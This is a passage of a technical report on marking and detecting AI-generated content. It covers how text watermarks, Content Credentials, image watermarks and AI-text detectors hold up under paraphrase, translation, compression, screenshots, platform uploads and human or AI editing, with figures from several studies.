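At each step, a multilingual encoder turns the three preceding tokens into one such list, or vector. The software takes a second vector for each likely next token from the language model's own table of word embeddings. It then multiplies both vectors by random matrices that it generates from the secret key. This hides the embeddings, which may be public, but approximately preserves the angles between them, so words that were close in meaning stay close. The angle θ between the two transformed vectors determines how strongly the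 software favors or disfavors the token:

bias = λ · tanh(c√n · cos θ)

Here n is the number of dimensions, c controls how quickly the bias levels off, and λ is its maximum size. Changing "cold" to "chilly" produces an unrelated green list for the next word in an ordinary watermark, but in DEW the angle and the bias change only a little. The detector adds up these biases over the finished text.

The researchers tested DEW and ten other schemes on 200-token texts that Llama-3.2-3B wrote and GPT-4o mini then paraphrased or translated. The table shows detection rates for some of the schemes at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

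| Watermark | Original text | Paraphrase | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| DEW, gentler setting | 98.6% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 24.3% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

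The second row is directly relevant to the analyst's German report. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and detection of that watermark was barely better than chance after translation into German.

The other rows suggest that giving similar scores to similar next words helps a watermark survive translation. ATW and SIR use the meaning of the preceding text but do not deliberately score similar next words alike. Both do well after a paraphrase, but ATW is useless after translation. X-SIR extends SIR by giving groups of similar words a shared bias, which improved detection in German, though the difference in French is within the variation between runs. DEW uses the meaning of both the preceding text and the next word, and does best in both languages.

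The German and French figures need some caution because the researchers set the thresholds on English text. A detector might give German text higher scores whether or not it carries a watermark. A result for UnbiasedWM, which has no semantic component, hints at this. Its detector flagged 17.0% of its German translations, far more than SynthID-Text's did. That detector relies on the language model's word probabilities, which may behave differently in German. Checking this would require running each detector on unmarked German text, but the test used only unmarked English, so some of DEW's 52.1% may not come from the watermark.

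A stronger signal also lowers text quality. When GPT-4o mini compared marked with unmarked texts, the unmarked version won 4.6 percentage points more often than it lost at the gentler setting and 10.8 points more often at the stronger one. For SynthID-Text, the gap was close to zero. Generating a text took 3.8 seconds without a watermark, 4.8 seconds with DEW, and 10.2 seconds with ATW, the best scheme after paraphrasing. Detection took 6 seconds per text with ATW and 0.05 seconds with DEW.

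Some semantic watermarks work on whole sentences and are even slower. SemStamp writes a sentence, checks whether its meaning falls in a region the key permits, and tries again if it does not. Wang and Li found that SemStamp generated 35 tokens for every one it kept and ran at 2.7% of normal speed.

### What a summary would leave

Paraphrase and translation are easier cases for a semantic watermark than summaries, because they are meant to preserve all of the meaning, while a summary leaves most of it out. The main DEW experiments cover paraphrase and translation, but they allow a rough estimate for summaries.

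A detection rate of 52.1% at the 1% threshold implies that the average German translation had a z of about 2.4. Suppose a summary were a tenth as long but preserved the meaning of what it kept as well as the translation did. Because z grows with the square root of length, the average z would fall to about 0.75, and the detector would catch roughly 6% of such summaries. If the original had 2,000 tokens instead of 200, its summary would be as long as the translated texts and, by the same assumption, about as detectable.

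That assumption is optimistic for summaries. DEW scores each word against the three tokens before it, so it relies on the meaning of a short phrase. When a summarizer joins a figure from one paragraph to a cause from another, many of the resulting phrases have no counterpart in the original and score no better than chance. Sentence-level marks have the same problem, because merging two sentences produces one with a new meaning, which falls in a permitted region only by chance.

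The summarizing test by Liu and colleagues, in which the spelled-out string was damaged most, is consistent with this. The test expanded each summary back to full length, so its results do not include the additional loss that shorter text causes.

Semantic watermarks survive more rewording than token-level marks, but they have the same limit, because a summary that omits a sentence removes that sentence's scores.

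### Marks that do not depend on one tokenizer

A watermark can also become unreadable without any edit if the detector divides the text into tokens differently from the model that wrote it. The word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama. When Wang and Li gave the SynthID-Text detector the wrong tokenizer, its detection rate fell from 100% to 0.6%, no better than chance. Sentence-level semantic watermarks similarly depend on the embedding model. Replacing it cut detection of SemStamp's watermark from 99.1% to 3.8%, so a company that upgrades its embedding model must keep the old one to detect watermarks in older texts.

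A detector could try several tokenizers in turn, but this is another search that raises the false positive rate. With six tokenizers, each with a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 5.8% of human texts.

ByteMark avoids the problem by scoring bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte per English letter. The key and the eight preceding bytes determine a score between 0 and 1 for every possible next byte. The software averages these scores over the bytes of each candidate token and favors the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest averages. Detection requires only the text and the key, and it succeeded on 99.5% of unedited texts from three models with different tokenizers. Watermarking slowed generation to 97.4% of normal speed.

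The detector counts each combination of byte and context only once, because repeated phrases are not independent evidence. This matters for translated text because, at a threshold that should flag 2.3% of human texts, the detector flagged 4.0% of German and 5.1% of Chinese ones when it counted every repetition. When it counted each combination once, it flagged between 1.9% and 2.4% of texts in all five collections of human text.

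Watermarking bytes does not protect the mark against rewriting, however. Changing one letter can spoil the score for that letter and for the next eight bytes. After Dipper paraphrased the text, ByteMark's AUROC was 0.75, below the ordinary green list's 0.86. But because bytes are a shared format, the program doing the rewriting can put the mark back. When Dipper applied the same watermark as it paraphrased, AUROC was above 0.999.

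### Marking the text again

In post-hoc watermarking, a language model paraphrases a finished text, which it may not have written, and adds a watermark as it chooses the new words. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, split a text into chunks, have a model reword each one without changing its meaning, and combine the watermark scores from all the chunks. Because nobody is waiting for the text as it is generated, the software can use more computation, for example to compare several versions of a passage.

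The method worked well on books and Wikipedia articles. Larger models preserved the meaning better, but smaller ones allowed stronger watermarks because their next-word predictions were less certain. Most of the watermarks did poorly on code, which leaves little room for rewording.

Re-marking is the only approach here that could handle a thorough translation or a short summary, provided the new text is long enough to hold a mark. It has to come after the last substantial edit, and adding the mark through a separate paraphrase changes the author's wording again. Re-marking also depends on cooperation. EU rules do not require translation tools to mark their output, and a format such as ByteMark's works across companies only if they share a key. Wang and Li point out that a leak of that key would expose every participant's watermark.

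The new mark also provides different evidence from the old one. It does not show that a model composed the text, because Fernandez and colleagues designed their method partly to protect copyrighted documents, which people may well have written. To preserve the original evidence, a translation program would have to check for a watermark before translating and pass on the result, for instance in a log entry.

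## File labels and media watermarks under conversion, compression and screenshots

Plain text consists only of its words, so any mark has to be in the words themselves. An image, recording or PDF file can also store a label alongside its content. The label can hold much more information than a watermark, such as who made the file, when, and with what software. But it is easier to lose, because a program can copy the content without the label.

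### What a Content Credential proves

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest, the central part of a Content Credential, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A camera can write a manifest when it takes a photograph, and an image generator can use one to record that it made the picture.

To sign a manifest, the software computes a hash of the file, a short string of digits that changes if the file's contents change. It adds the hash to the statements and signs them with a private key that only the signer holds. A certificate links the matching public key to a named organization, much as certificates do for secure websites.

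A checker then uses the public key to see whether the manifest has changed since signing, recomputes the hash to see whether the file still matches, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. Anyone can run these tests because none needs a secret key.

The hash cannot cover the whole file, because the manifest is part of it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard therefore allows an "exclusion range", and that checkers cannot detect changes to the bits inside it.

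A valid signature is strong evidence because forging one would require the private key. It shows that the named organization signed the statements in the manifest and that the covered parts of the file are unchanged. But Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, note that a signature cannot reveal events nobody recorded or establish that the scene itself is true. A missing manifest or watermark proves nothing, since most files never had one.

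A manifest can also be present but fail the tests. If a program brightens a photograph and copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash no longer matches. The checker can report that the file has changed, but not how. A manifest can fail even when the picture is intact. *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*, a page from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, links to a photograph from the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose signature no longer validates because the certificate is too old.

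Labels can produce false evidence just as text watermarks can. If someone asks Claude to convert a chart they drew by hand, the file may come back with a label from Anthropic.

### Re-saving, conversion and screenshots

A program converts a JPEG to a PNG by decoding the picture into a grid of pixels and writing the grid to a new file. The new file has no Content Credentials manifest unless the program's developers added support for them. Copying the old manifest wouldn't be enough, because the new file has different bytes and therefore a different hash. The program has to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one. Re-saving a file in the same format causes the same problem. A screenshot never copies the manifest.

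Whether the label survives can depend on details that users have no reason to notice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The video kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

These losses are all-or-nothing. Unlike a weakened text watermark, a lost manifest leaves no partial trace to look for.

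### What platforms keep and what they show

Social media platforms usually resize and recompress uploads, which creates a new file. A platform can first read the label in the original file and show users a notice. It can separately decide whether to keep the label in the new file. Tests have found failures at both steps.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a Sora video with valid Content Credentials on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video "altered or synthetic", and users had to open the description to see the label.

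The news site Indicator ran a larger test of labeling in October 2025, and five platforms correctly labeled 169 of the 516 AI-generated posts it published. For a March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator's reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten tools in September 2026 to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

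| Platform | Labeled, Indicator, March 2026 | Labeled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The two tests used different mixes of tools, so most differences between the columns mean little. Instagram's improvement is probably real, though, because in September it labeled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used.

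Many of the missed files carried a readable label. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had at least one standard signal that AI had made them. TikTok and YouTube say they check for Content Credentials, but neither labeled OpenAI's files, which had them. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Meta AI's images in Indicator's March test were marked in a standard photo-metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube evidently did not. The platforms failed to read these labels and could fix that by checking more fields.

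When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, a watermark in the pixels. OpenAI's tool checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials, and probably found the watermark too. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files. Labeled videos downloaded from the other platforms will often have no label when they are posted elsewhere.

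### Watermarks in pixels and sound

A media watermark survives copying because it is part of the picture or sound. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version of SynthID, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder looks for those changes. By 2025, Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames.

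The developers train both networks to minimize the decoder's errors after ordinary processing:

minimize E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and τ is a randomly chosen operation such as compression or rotation. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder misses a marked image or flags an unmarked one, and E averages over many images and operations. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit ε. Training therefore favors patterns that survive the operations on the developers' list. Those patterns may not survive operations left off the list, and Gowal and colleagues found that earlier lists often omitted common ones such as small rotations and flips.

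A watermark holds much less information than a manifest. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits, the equivalent of 17 letters of English text. That is enough for an identification number but not for a signed editing history. Detection is also statistical, so it can produce false positives, and it requires a decoder made for that watermark.

### Compression, resizing and cropping

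The European Commission's Code of Practice sorts typical processing into three groups by what happens to the samples, which are an image's pixels or a recording's successive measurements. In-place modifications, such as compression, noise and filtering, change the samples' values but not their positions. The Code also puts screenshots in this group. Desynchronization moves the samples, for example by cropping, resizing, rotating or mirroring an image, or by pitch shifting or time stretching sound. The third group takes content through the "analogue hole", for example by printing and scanning a picture or recording a loudspeaker.

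Moving the samples can do more damage than changing their values because a decoder checks for the watermark's pattern in a certain place or at a certain scale. Cropping ten pixels from the left edge of a picture shifts every remaining pixel by ten places without changing its color. Slowing a one-minute recording by 1% makes its last sound arrive 0.6 seconds late.

The results from Gowal and colleagues show this difference. They marked 10,000 photographs (512 × 512 pixels) with each of several watermarks and applied 30 operations at random strengths. Their "quality" category corresponds roughly to compression and similar in-place changes, and their "spatial" category to changes of position. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, rounded to whole percentages.

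| Watermark | Quality | Spatial | Combined operations | Combined, strongest settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 100% | 84% | 96% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 100% | 68% | 85% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100% | 41% | 65% | 21% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 90% | 61% | 23% | 7% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 25% | 50% | 27% |

Detectors found nearly every mark in unaltered images, so the losses come from the processing. StegaStamp shows that compression alone is a poor test of a watermark. It scored perfectly in the quality category, but its detector missed three quarters of the images after spatial changes, even though human raters found that it left more visible artifacts than any of the other watermarks.

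Google's product did best in a test that Google designed, and the product's developers chose the operations, so independent tests might find a smaller lead. The result is still good evidence that training can make a watermark withstand both kinds of change.

Some watermarks withstand compression and cropping but are vulnerable to resizing. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) places its mark in an image's middle frequencies, patterns coarser than fine grain but finer than broad areas of light and shade. JPEG compression mainly discards the finest detail, so the mark survives. Cropping also leaves it readable, because the pattern's spacing stays the same in the part that remains. Resizing is the main threat because it changes that spacing. If an image's width is halved, a pattern that repeated every eight pixels repeats every four, and the detector checks the wrong frequency.

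Designers can also limit the damage from cropping by marking many small blocks separately. The block-based watermark in *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) reached detection rates of up to 91% when up to half of the image was missing.

Video and audio watermarks are subject to the same operations in time as well as space, but Gowal and colleagues describe the research on them as sparse. The September upload test provides some field evidence because it included videos, and SynthID remained readable after the platforms' processing.

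### Printing, scanning and AI editing

Printing and scanning an image damages it in several ways. The printer replaces smooth color with dots, the scanner adds blur and noise, the page is usually slightly crooked, and the new file usually has a different resolution. Photographing a screen adds perspective distortion and glare. Both processes remove the manifest, and the watermark has to survive changes to pixel values and positions at once, as in the last two columns of the table.

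Converting an image can also severely weaken detectors that look for traces of AI generation instead of a watermark. Jia and colleagues collected results on images that had passed through a physical medium or a screen and back into digital form. DIRE, which tests how closely an image-generating model can reconstruct a picture, correctly classified 79.4% of images overall but only 1.4% of these recaptured fakes. GramNet, which relies on texture, recognized 79.5% of them. Like watermark readers, these detectors depend on small details in the pixels, and the loss varied enormously with which details they used.

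AI editing is closer to paraphrase, because a model generates new pixels instead of altering the old ones. Jia and colleagues also report a comparison of nine watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. VINE-R, one of the strongest, was detected 96.5% of the time after an AI tool edited part of the image and 93.0% of the time after it edited the whole image. When a model turned the still image into a video, VINE-R's detection rate fell to 36.3%, and the highest rate among the nine was 39.6%.

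### Two layers under the Code

No single mark currently meets all the legal requirements for most media, so Measure 1.1 of the Code requires at least two. Companies that sign the Code must attach digitally signed metadata and add an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and text in a container such as a PDF or Word document. A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works as well as the two together. The Code also makes an exception for products that generate content only inside a closed environment and prevent it from leaving.

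Under the Code, free-form text such as a chatbot's answer needs only a watermark, because it has nowhere to put metadata. Very short text, currently defined as under 200 tokens, does not need a watermark either, so a two-sentence answer can comply with the Code and carry no mark. Paragraphs copied out of a marked PDF also become free-form text. They lose the file's metadata, which leaves the text watermark as their only mark.

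Measure 1.2 covers metadata already attached to material when it enters an AI system. Signatories must use their best efforts to keep it, except where legitimate processing requires a change. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamppost from a picture with a Content Credential, the tool's provider should pass the credential on with the edited picture. The measure does not mention existing watermarks, although the edit may damage those too.

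The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. This is a serious gap, because uploads removed most of the metadata in the September test.

A surviving watermark also helps only if the person checking the file knows which company's detector to use. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes a tool that checks for both the file label and the watermark, but at launch it covered only OpenAI's own content. If the tool finds neither, OpenAI draws no conclusion about the image's origin. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of finding or querying the right detector.

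### When the second layer helps

How much a second layer adds depends on whether the same operation removes both. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that it is still readable after the processing it is likely to meet, given that it was readable before. If a label has durability D₁ and a watermark D₂, and they fail independently, the share of files with at least one readable mark is

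1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 AI-generated images that all started with both a metadata label and a watermark. An email system strips the metadata from 600 of them without changing the pixels, so D₁ is 0.4. An editor also crops and rotates some of the images in a program that preserves Content Credentials, and 200 watermarks become unreadable, so D₂ is 0.8. If the editor's choices are unrelated to which images went through the email system, about 60% of those 200 images have also lost their label. That leaves about 120 images with no readable mark, compared with 200 if there had been only a watermark, because about 80 still have their labels.

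Now suppose the damage comes from screenshots instead. Readers send in 600 of the images as screenshots and the other 400 as original files. Every screenshot loses its label. Phones also shrink the pictures to fit the screen, and readers trim the edges, which makes 200 of the 600 watermarks unreadable. The label's durability is still 0.4 and the watermark's is still 0.8, but the 200 images with unreadable watermarks have all lost their labels too, so the newspaper can identify 800 images as AI-generated, the same number as with the watermark alone.

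The labels on the 400 original files are still useful because they name the signer and may list edits, but they do not help identify any image that has lost its watermark. A company that tested each mark separately and multiplied the failure rates would expect 120 unidentifiable images and get 200. To find the right number, it has to take screenshots of files that carry both marks and count how many screenshots have neither.

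## AI-text detectors on edited, polished and translated writing

An AI-text detector can look for signs of a model in a text's style, even if the text never had a watermark or has lost it. Editing changes style, so a detector can mistake a model's text for human writing after a person revises it, or flag a person's text as machine-written after a model corrects it.

### Detectors that measure predictability

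One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that models choose likely words more often than people do. The detector runs the text through its own language model, the scorer, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the scorer gives to the tokens:

L = (1 / T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given everything before it. A score closer to zero means the text is more predictable.

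Suppose a model writes "cold and overcast all day", and the scorer gives the five words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.93. If an editor changes "overcast" to "leaden", which has a probability of 0.002, the average falls to −1.85, assuming the other probabilities stay the same. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of −1.69 for this score, chosen so that about 5% of human texts would score above it, so the edit makes a machine phrase look human. If a person writes "leaden" and accepts a model's suggestion of "overcast", the human phrase looks machine-written. One word matters much less in a long text, but 20 such replacements in a 400-word essay still move the average by 0.23.

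Raw predictability is now a poor way to detect AI text, even when no one has edited it. Tang and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than chance, on unedited texts from eight open models. They measured predictability with Falcon-7B, and text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B usually scored as less predictable than human writing, while text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B usually scored as more predictable.

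Newer detectors compare each score with what the scorer would expect at that point in the text. Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), the method that Tang and colleagues propose, calculates two probabilities for each token: p, given all the preceding text, and q, given only the token just before. The ratio shows how much the earlier text helps to predict the token. CPD then subtracts the help that the scorer would expect on average:

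δ_t = log(p(x_t) / q(x_t)) − Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum covers every token v that could have come next. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.2 after the whole sentence and 0.01 after "and" alone, the first term is about 3.0. If the expected value is 2.2, the difference is 0.8. CPD adds up these differences and divides the total by their expected standard deviation. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text. On the same unedited texts, CPD's AUROC was 0.94.

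### Detectors that learn from examples

The other kind of detector is a classifier, which learns the difference between human and machine writing from labeled examples. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that represents each token as a point in a "style space". It measures how close each point is to typical human writing and to the writing of seven families of models, then averages the scores of the most machine-like quarter of the tokens. Averaging only that quarter keeps the human writing in a long document from masking a machine-written paragraph.

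The best detectors are very accurate on text that nobody has tried to disguise. RAID, a public benchmark, ranks detectors by the share of machine-written texts they catch at a false positive rate of 1%. In September 2026, Grammarly's detector caught 99.7% of undisguised machine-written texts, MELD 99.4%, QuillBot's detector 99.2% and GPTZero 95.7%. Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the text is, caught 69.5%. Each text in this test was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, so the scores don't measure how detectors treat a person's draft after a model has polished it.

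### Who drafted a text and who worded it

If a researcher writes an essay and asks Claude to polish it, the argument and evidence are the researcher's, but many of the words are Claude's. Whether a detector should flag the essay depends on what the detector's user wants to know. A university that bans AI drafting but allows help with language would consider a flag a false accusation, while a publisher that wants to know about any AI wording would consider it correct. A more accurate detector cannot settle this, because the university and the publisher want to detect different things.

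Some detectors are better at identifying who wrote a draft, and others at identifying whose style the final version has. Tang and colleagues tested eight detectors on HART, a benchmark that includes human drafts edited by AI and AI drafts reworked by a model, a tool or a person. They calculated AUROC twice from the same scores, grouping the texts first by who wrote the draft and then by whose style the final version was supposed to have. CPD had an AUROC of 0.89 for the draft and 0.66 for the style, compared with 0.71 and 0.77 for Binoculars and 0.52 and 0.74 for plain log-likelihood. Two detectors can therefore disagree about the researcher's essay even if both are working properly.

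### Human drafts that a model has polished

To measure the effect of polishing, Tang and colleagues selected 936 human drafts from GEN, a benchmark that also contains versions edited by three language models. For each draft, they took three edited versions, one from each of three bands based on how much of the text the model had changed. They compared each set with the same 936 texts that models had written from scratch. The table gives AUROC and the share of those machine texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

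| Detector | Original drafts | 20–40% edited | 40–60% edited | 60–80% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.47 / 10% | 0.43 / 9% | 0.39 / 6% | 0.35 / 4% |
| LRR | 0.52 / 18% | 0.53 / 18% | 0.51 / 14% | 0.48 / 9% |
| TempTest | 0.45 / 19% | 0.36 / 13% | 0.30 / 7% | 0.25 / 4% |
| NTS | 0.67 / 33% | 0.55 / 22% | 0.46 / 13% | 0.38 / 7% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 / 23% | 0.33 / 15% | 0.28 / 8% | 0.22 / 3% |
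| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 / 26% | 0.34 / 16% | 0.29 / 10% | 0.25 / 5% |
| Lastde++ | 0.69 / 44% | 0.55 / 26% | 0.49 / 19% | 0.42 / 9% |
| CPD | 0.94 / 79% | 0.88 / 69% | 0.82 / 58% | 0.78 / 52% |

Detection rates fell only because the human drafts were edited, since the machine texts stayed the same. Polished drafts get more machine-like scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 5%, and the detector then misses more machine text. An operator who keeps the old threshold will instead wrongly flag more human writers. With the heaviest editing, Binoculars gave the human draft a more machine-like score than the machine text in 78% of pairs, although it was already slightly worse than chance on the unedited drafts.

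All eight detectors work from a language model's probabilities, so the table doesn't show how classifiers perform. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products on 100 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.AI correctly labeled 92 of the originals as human-written. Ten language models then polished the articles, with instructions to change 10% of the text. When Mistral or Gemma-3 did the polishing, Originality.AI labeled only 12 of the 100 as human-written.

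However, these edits were often much heavier than 10%. The researchers measured the overlap J between two versions, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If an editor swaps words one for one, the share of words replaced is about (1 − J) / (1 + J), which gives the estimates below.

| Polishing model | Words replaced (estimate) | Articles still judged human |
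|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 90 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23 |
| Llama 4 | 21% | 71 |
| Mistral | 21% | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 76 |
| Gemma-3 | 38% | 12 |

Light polishing by Claude did almost no harm. But Llama 4 and Mistral replaced about the same share of words with very different results, so both the editing model's style and the amount of editing seem to matter. The exact figures deserve some caution. Originality.AI's results were identical at the 10% and 25% settings for all ten models, even though the two settings generally produced different texts. The other product, ZeroGPT, wrongly flagged 38 of the 100 articles before any polishing and between 43 and 69 after polishing at the 10% setting.

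*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 14 features of style in 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Editing mainly changed lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. That feature does little to separate AI-generated texts from human ones. AI editing therefore leaves different traces from AI writing, which is evidence against treating a polished text as partway between human and machine writing.

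### Editing by people

Even editing without AI can change a detector's result. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing by native speakers. They ran 13 detectors at their default settings and calculated false positive rates for the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of modern AI.

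Those rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word. Plain log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the unedited manuscripts, mostly because of its threshold. When Tang and colleagues first set the threshold using human texts, the same score had a false positive rate of 4% to 6% on three English benchmarks.

The same corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. This is probably because correcting unusual phrasing makes a text more predictable, which raises Fast-DetectGPT's score, while MAGE learned other cues from its training examples. The changes differ in size between the paper's two sets of results, but not in direction. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, though that seems unlikely to explain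 opposite effects in different detectors.

People also revise machine drafts, and detectors seem to work better in this case. For *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) paid five annotators to revise 250 AI-generated texts. The annotators replaced words with synonyms, changed sentence structure and reordered sentences, and had to alter more than half of each text. An ordinary predictability detector still identified the revised texts with high accuracy. On the related HART benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of 101 AI drafts that people had rewritten, at a false positive rate of 5%, and CPD caught 69%.

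Machine text may be harder to detect after experts revise it. On Beemo, a collection of expert-edited machine texts, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 for MELD and between 0.51 and 0.69 for three public detectors. The paid annotators were told what kinds of changes to make, and an expert trying to improve a text may well make different ones.

Some AI edits to AI-written text have larger effects. Tang and colleagues tested 6,000 AI drafts from another benchmark, DetectRL-X, which also contains versions of each draft that AI had condensed, polished or expanded. At a false positive rate of 5%, CPD caught 66% of the originals, 54% of the condensed versions, 45% of the polished versions and nearly 100% of the expanded versions. It also caught 66% of a mixture of the three, so a reader who saw only the combined figure could conclude that rewriting made no difference.

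### Translation

A detector needs a separate threshold for each language. With a threshold set on English texts to give a 5% false positive rate, CPD wrongly flagged 10.7% of human texts in German and 11.8% in Spanish. It caught 61% of machine texts in German but only 21% in Russian. If the fact-checker used the English threshold on the German market report, the risk of a false accusation would therefore be roughly double what was intended. This test compared human and machine texts within each language, so it does not measure the effect of translation.

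Translated text also has a distinctive style, called translationese, that sets it apart from text originally written in the same language. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) cites earlier work which found that machine translations corrected by people showed exaggerated translationese and could resemble raw machine output more than human translation. Text that a writer translates with a program and then carefully corrects may therefore still look machine-written.

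Detectors trained on chatbot text do not necessarily recognize machine translation. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports tests of a classifier on Kazakh text, at a threshold intended to flag 1% of human texts. The classifier flagged 7.9% of machine translations from Russian, compared with 82.5% of passages that began with about 50 human words and continued with machine-generated text. The study did not pair the translations with their originals, so the result does not measure how much evidence translation removed.

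### Line breaks and other formatting

Formatting alone can change a detector's verdict. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that in several collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine texts were mostly single blocks. In one collection, checking for a double space separated the two with 99% accuracy.

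The researchers then gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones. As a control, they made the same kind of edit with a typical machine layout. On three sets of abstracts, the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of a public ChatGPT detector's correct decisions, over and above the control's effect. The detector was already weak, catching less than half of the machine abstracts before the edit. In a collection where the machine texts had the line breaks and the human ones did not, the effect went in the opposite direction, which is good evidence that the detector relies on layout. The average score from another classifier, RADAR, hardly changed on the abstracts.

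Formatting can also lead to false accusations. Li and colleagues put 400 human passages into eight formats, including lists, tables and headings. In the worst format, a classifier called ModernBERT-Detect flagged 7.7% of them as AI-written at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Converting every text to one standard format before scoring reduced this to 0.8%, so the formatting had caused errors without removing the evidence in the wording.

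### Training on edited text

One way to handle editing is to train detectors on edited texts. Li and colleagues trained MELD partly on about 1.5 million pairs of passages from scientific papers, each pairing a human original from before 2021 with an AI rewrite. On 400 new pairs, MELD gave every rewrite a higher score than its original. Standardizing the layout of texts before training also helps. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that, for detectors trained on collections with telltale formatting, this step raised F1 (a combined accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) from 0.33 to 0.65 on collections without such formatting.

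MELD learns to classify polished human writing as AI text, so it is good at finding AI wording but cannot prove that a person did not write the draft. It also estimates what the AI model did to the text. When Li and colleagues applied MELD to sections of papers on arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, it flagged 25.4% of those from January to July 2026, using a threshold that only about 1% of sections from before 2023 had exceeded. It predicted that most of the flagged sections had been polished or paraphrased and that fewer than 2% had been generated from scratch. Nobody can check these predictions against how the papers were actually written, but if they are even roughly right, it would usually be a mistake to read a flag as "AI wrote this paper."

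### Reporting a degree of AI involvement

Other detectors give more detailed results than yes or no. EditLens and GPTZero have a middle category for edited or mixed text, and *MixDetect* (2026) aims to estimate the extent of AI editing word by word. A university could learn more about the researcher's polished essay from such a result than from a plain flag.

The main difficulty is showing that the score measures only AI involvement. Park and colleagues found that detector scores shifted more when a human editor had changed more of the text, so a score that rises with AI editing could also rise when a colleague corrects the grammar. If AI editing leaves different traces from AI writing, a single scale from "human" to "AI" may not fit both.

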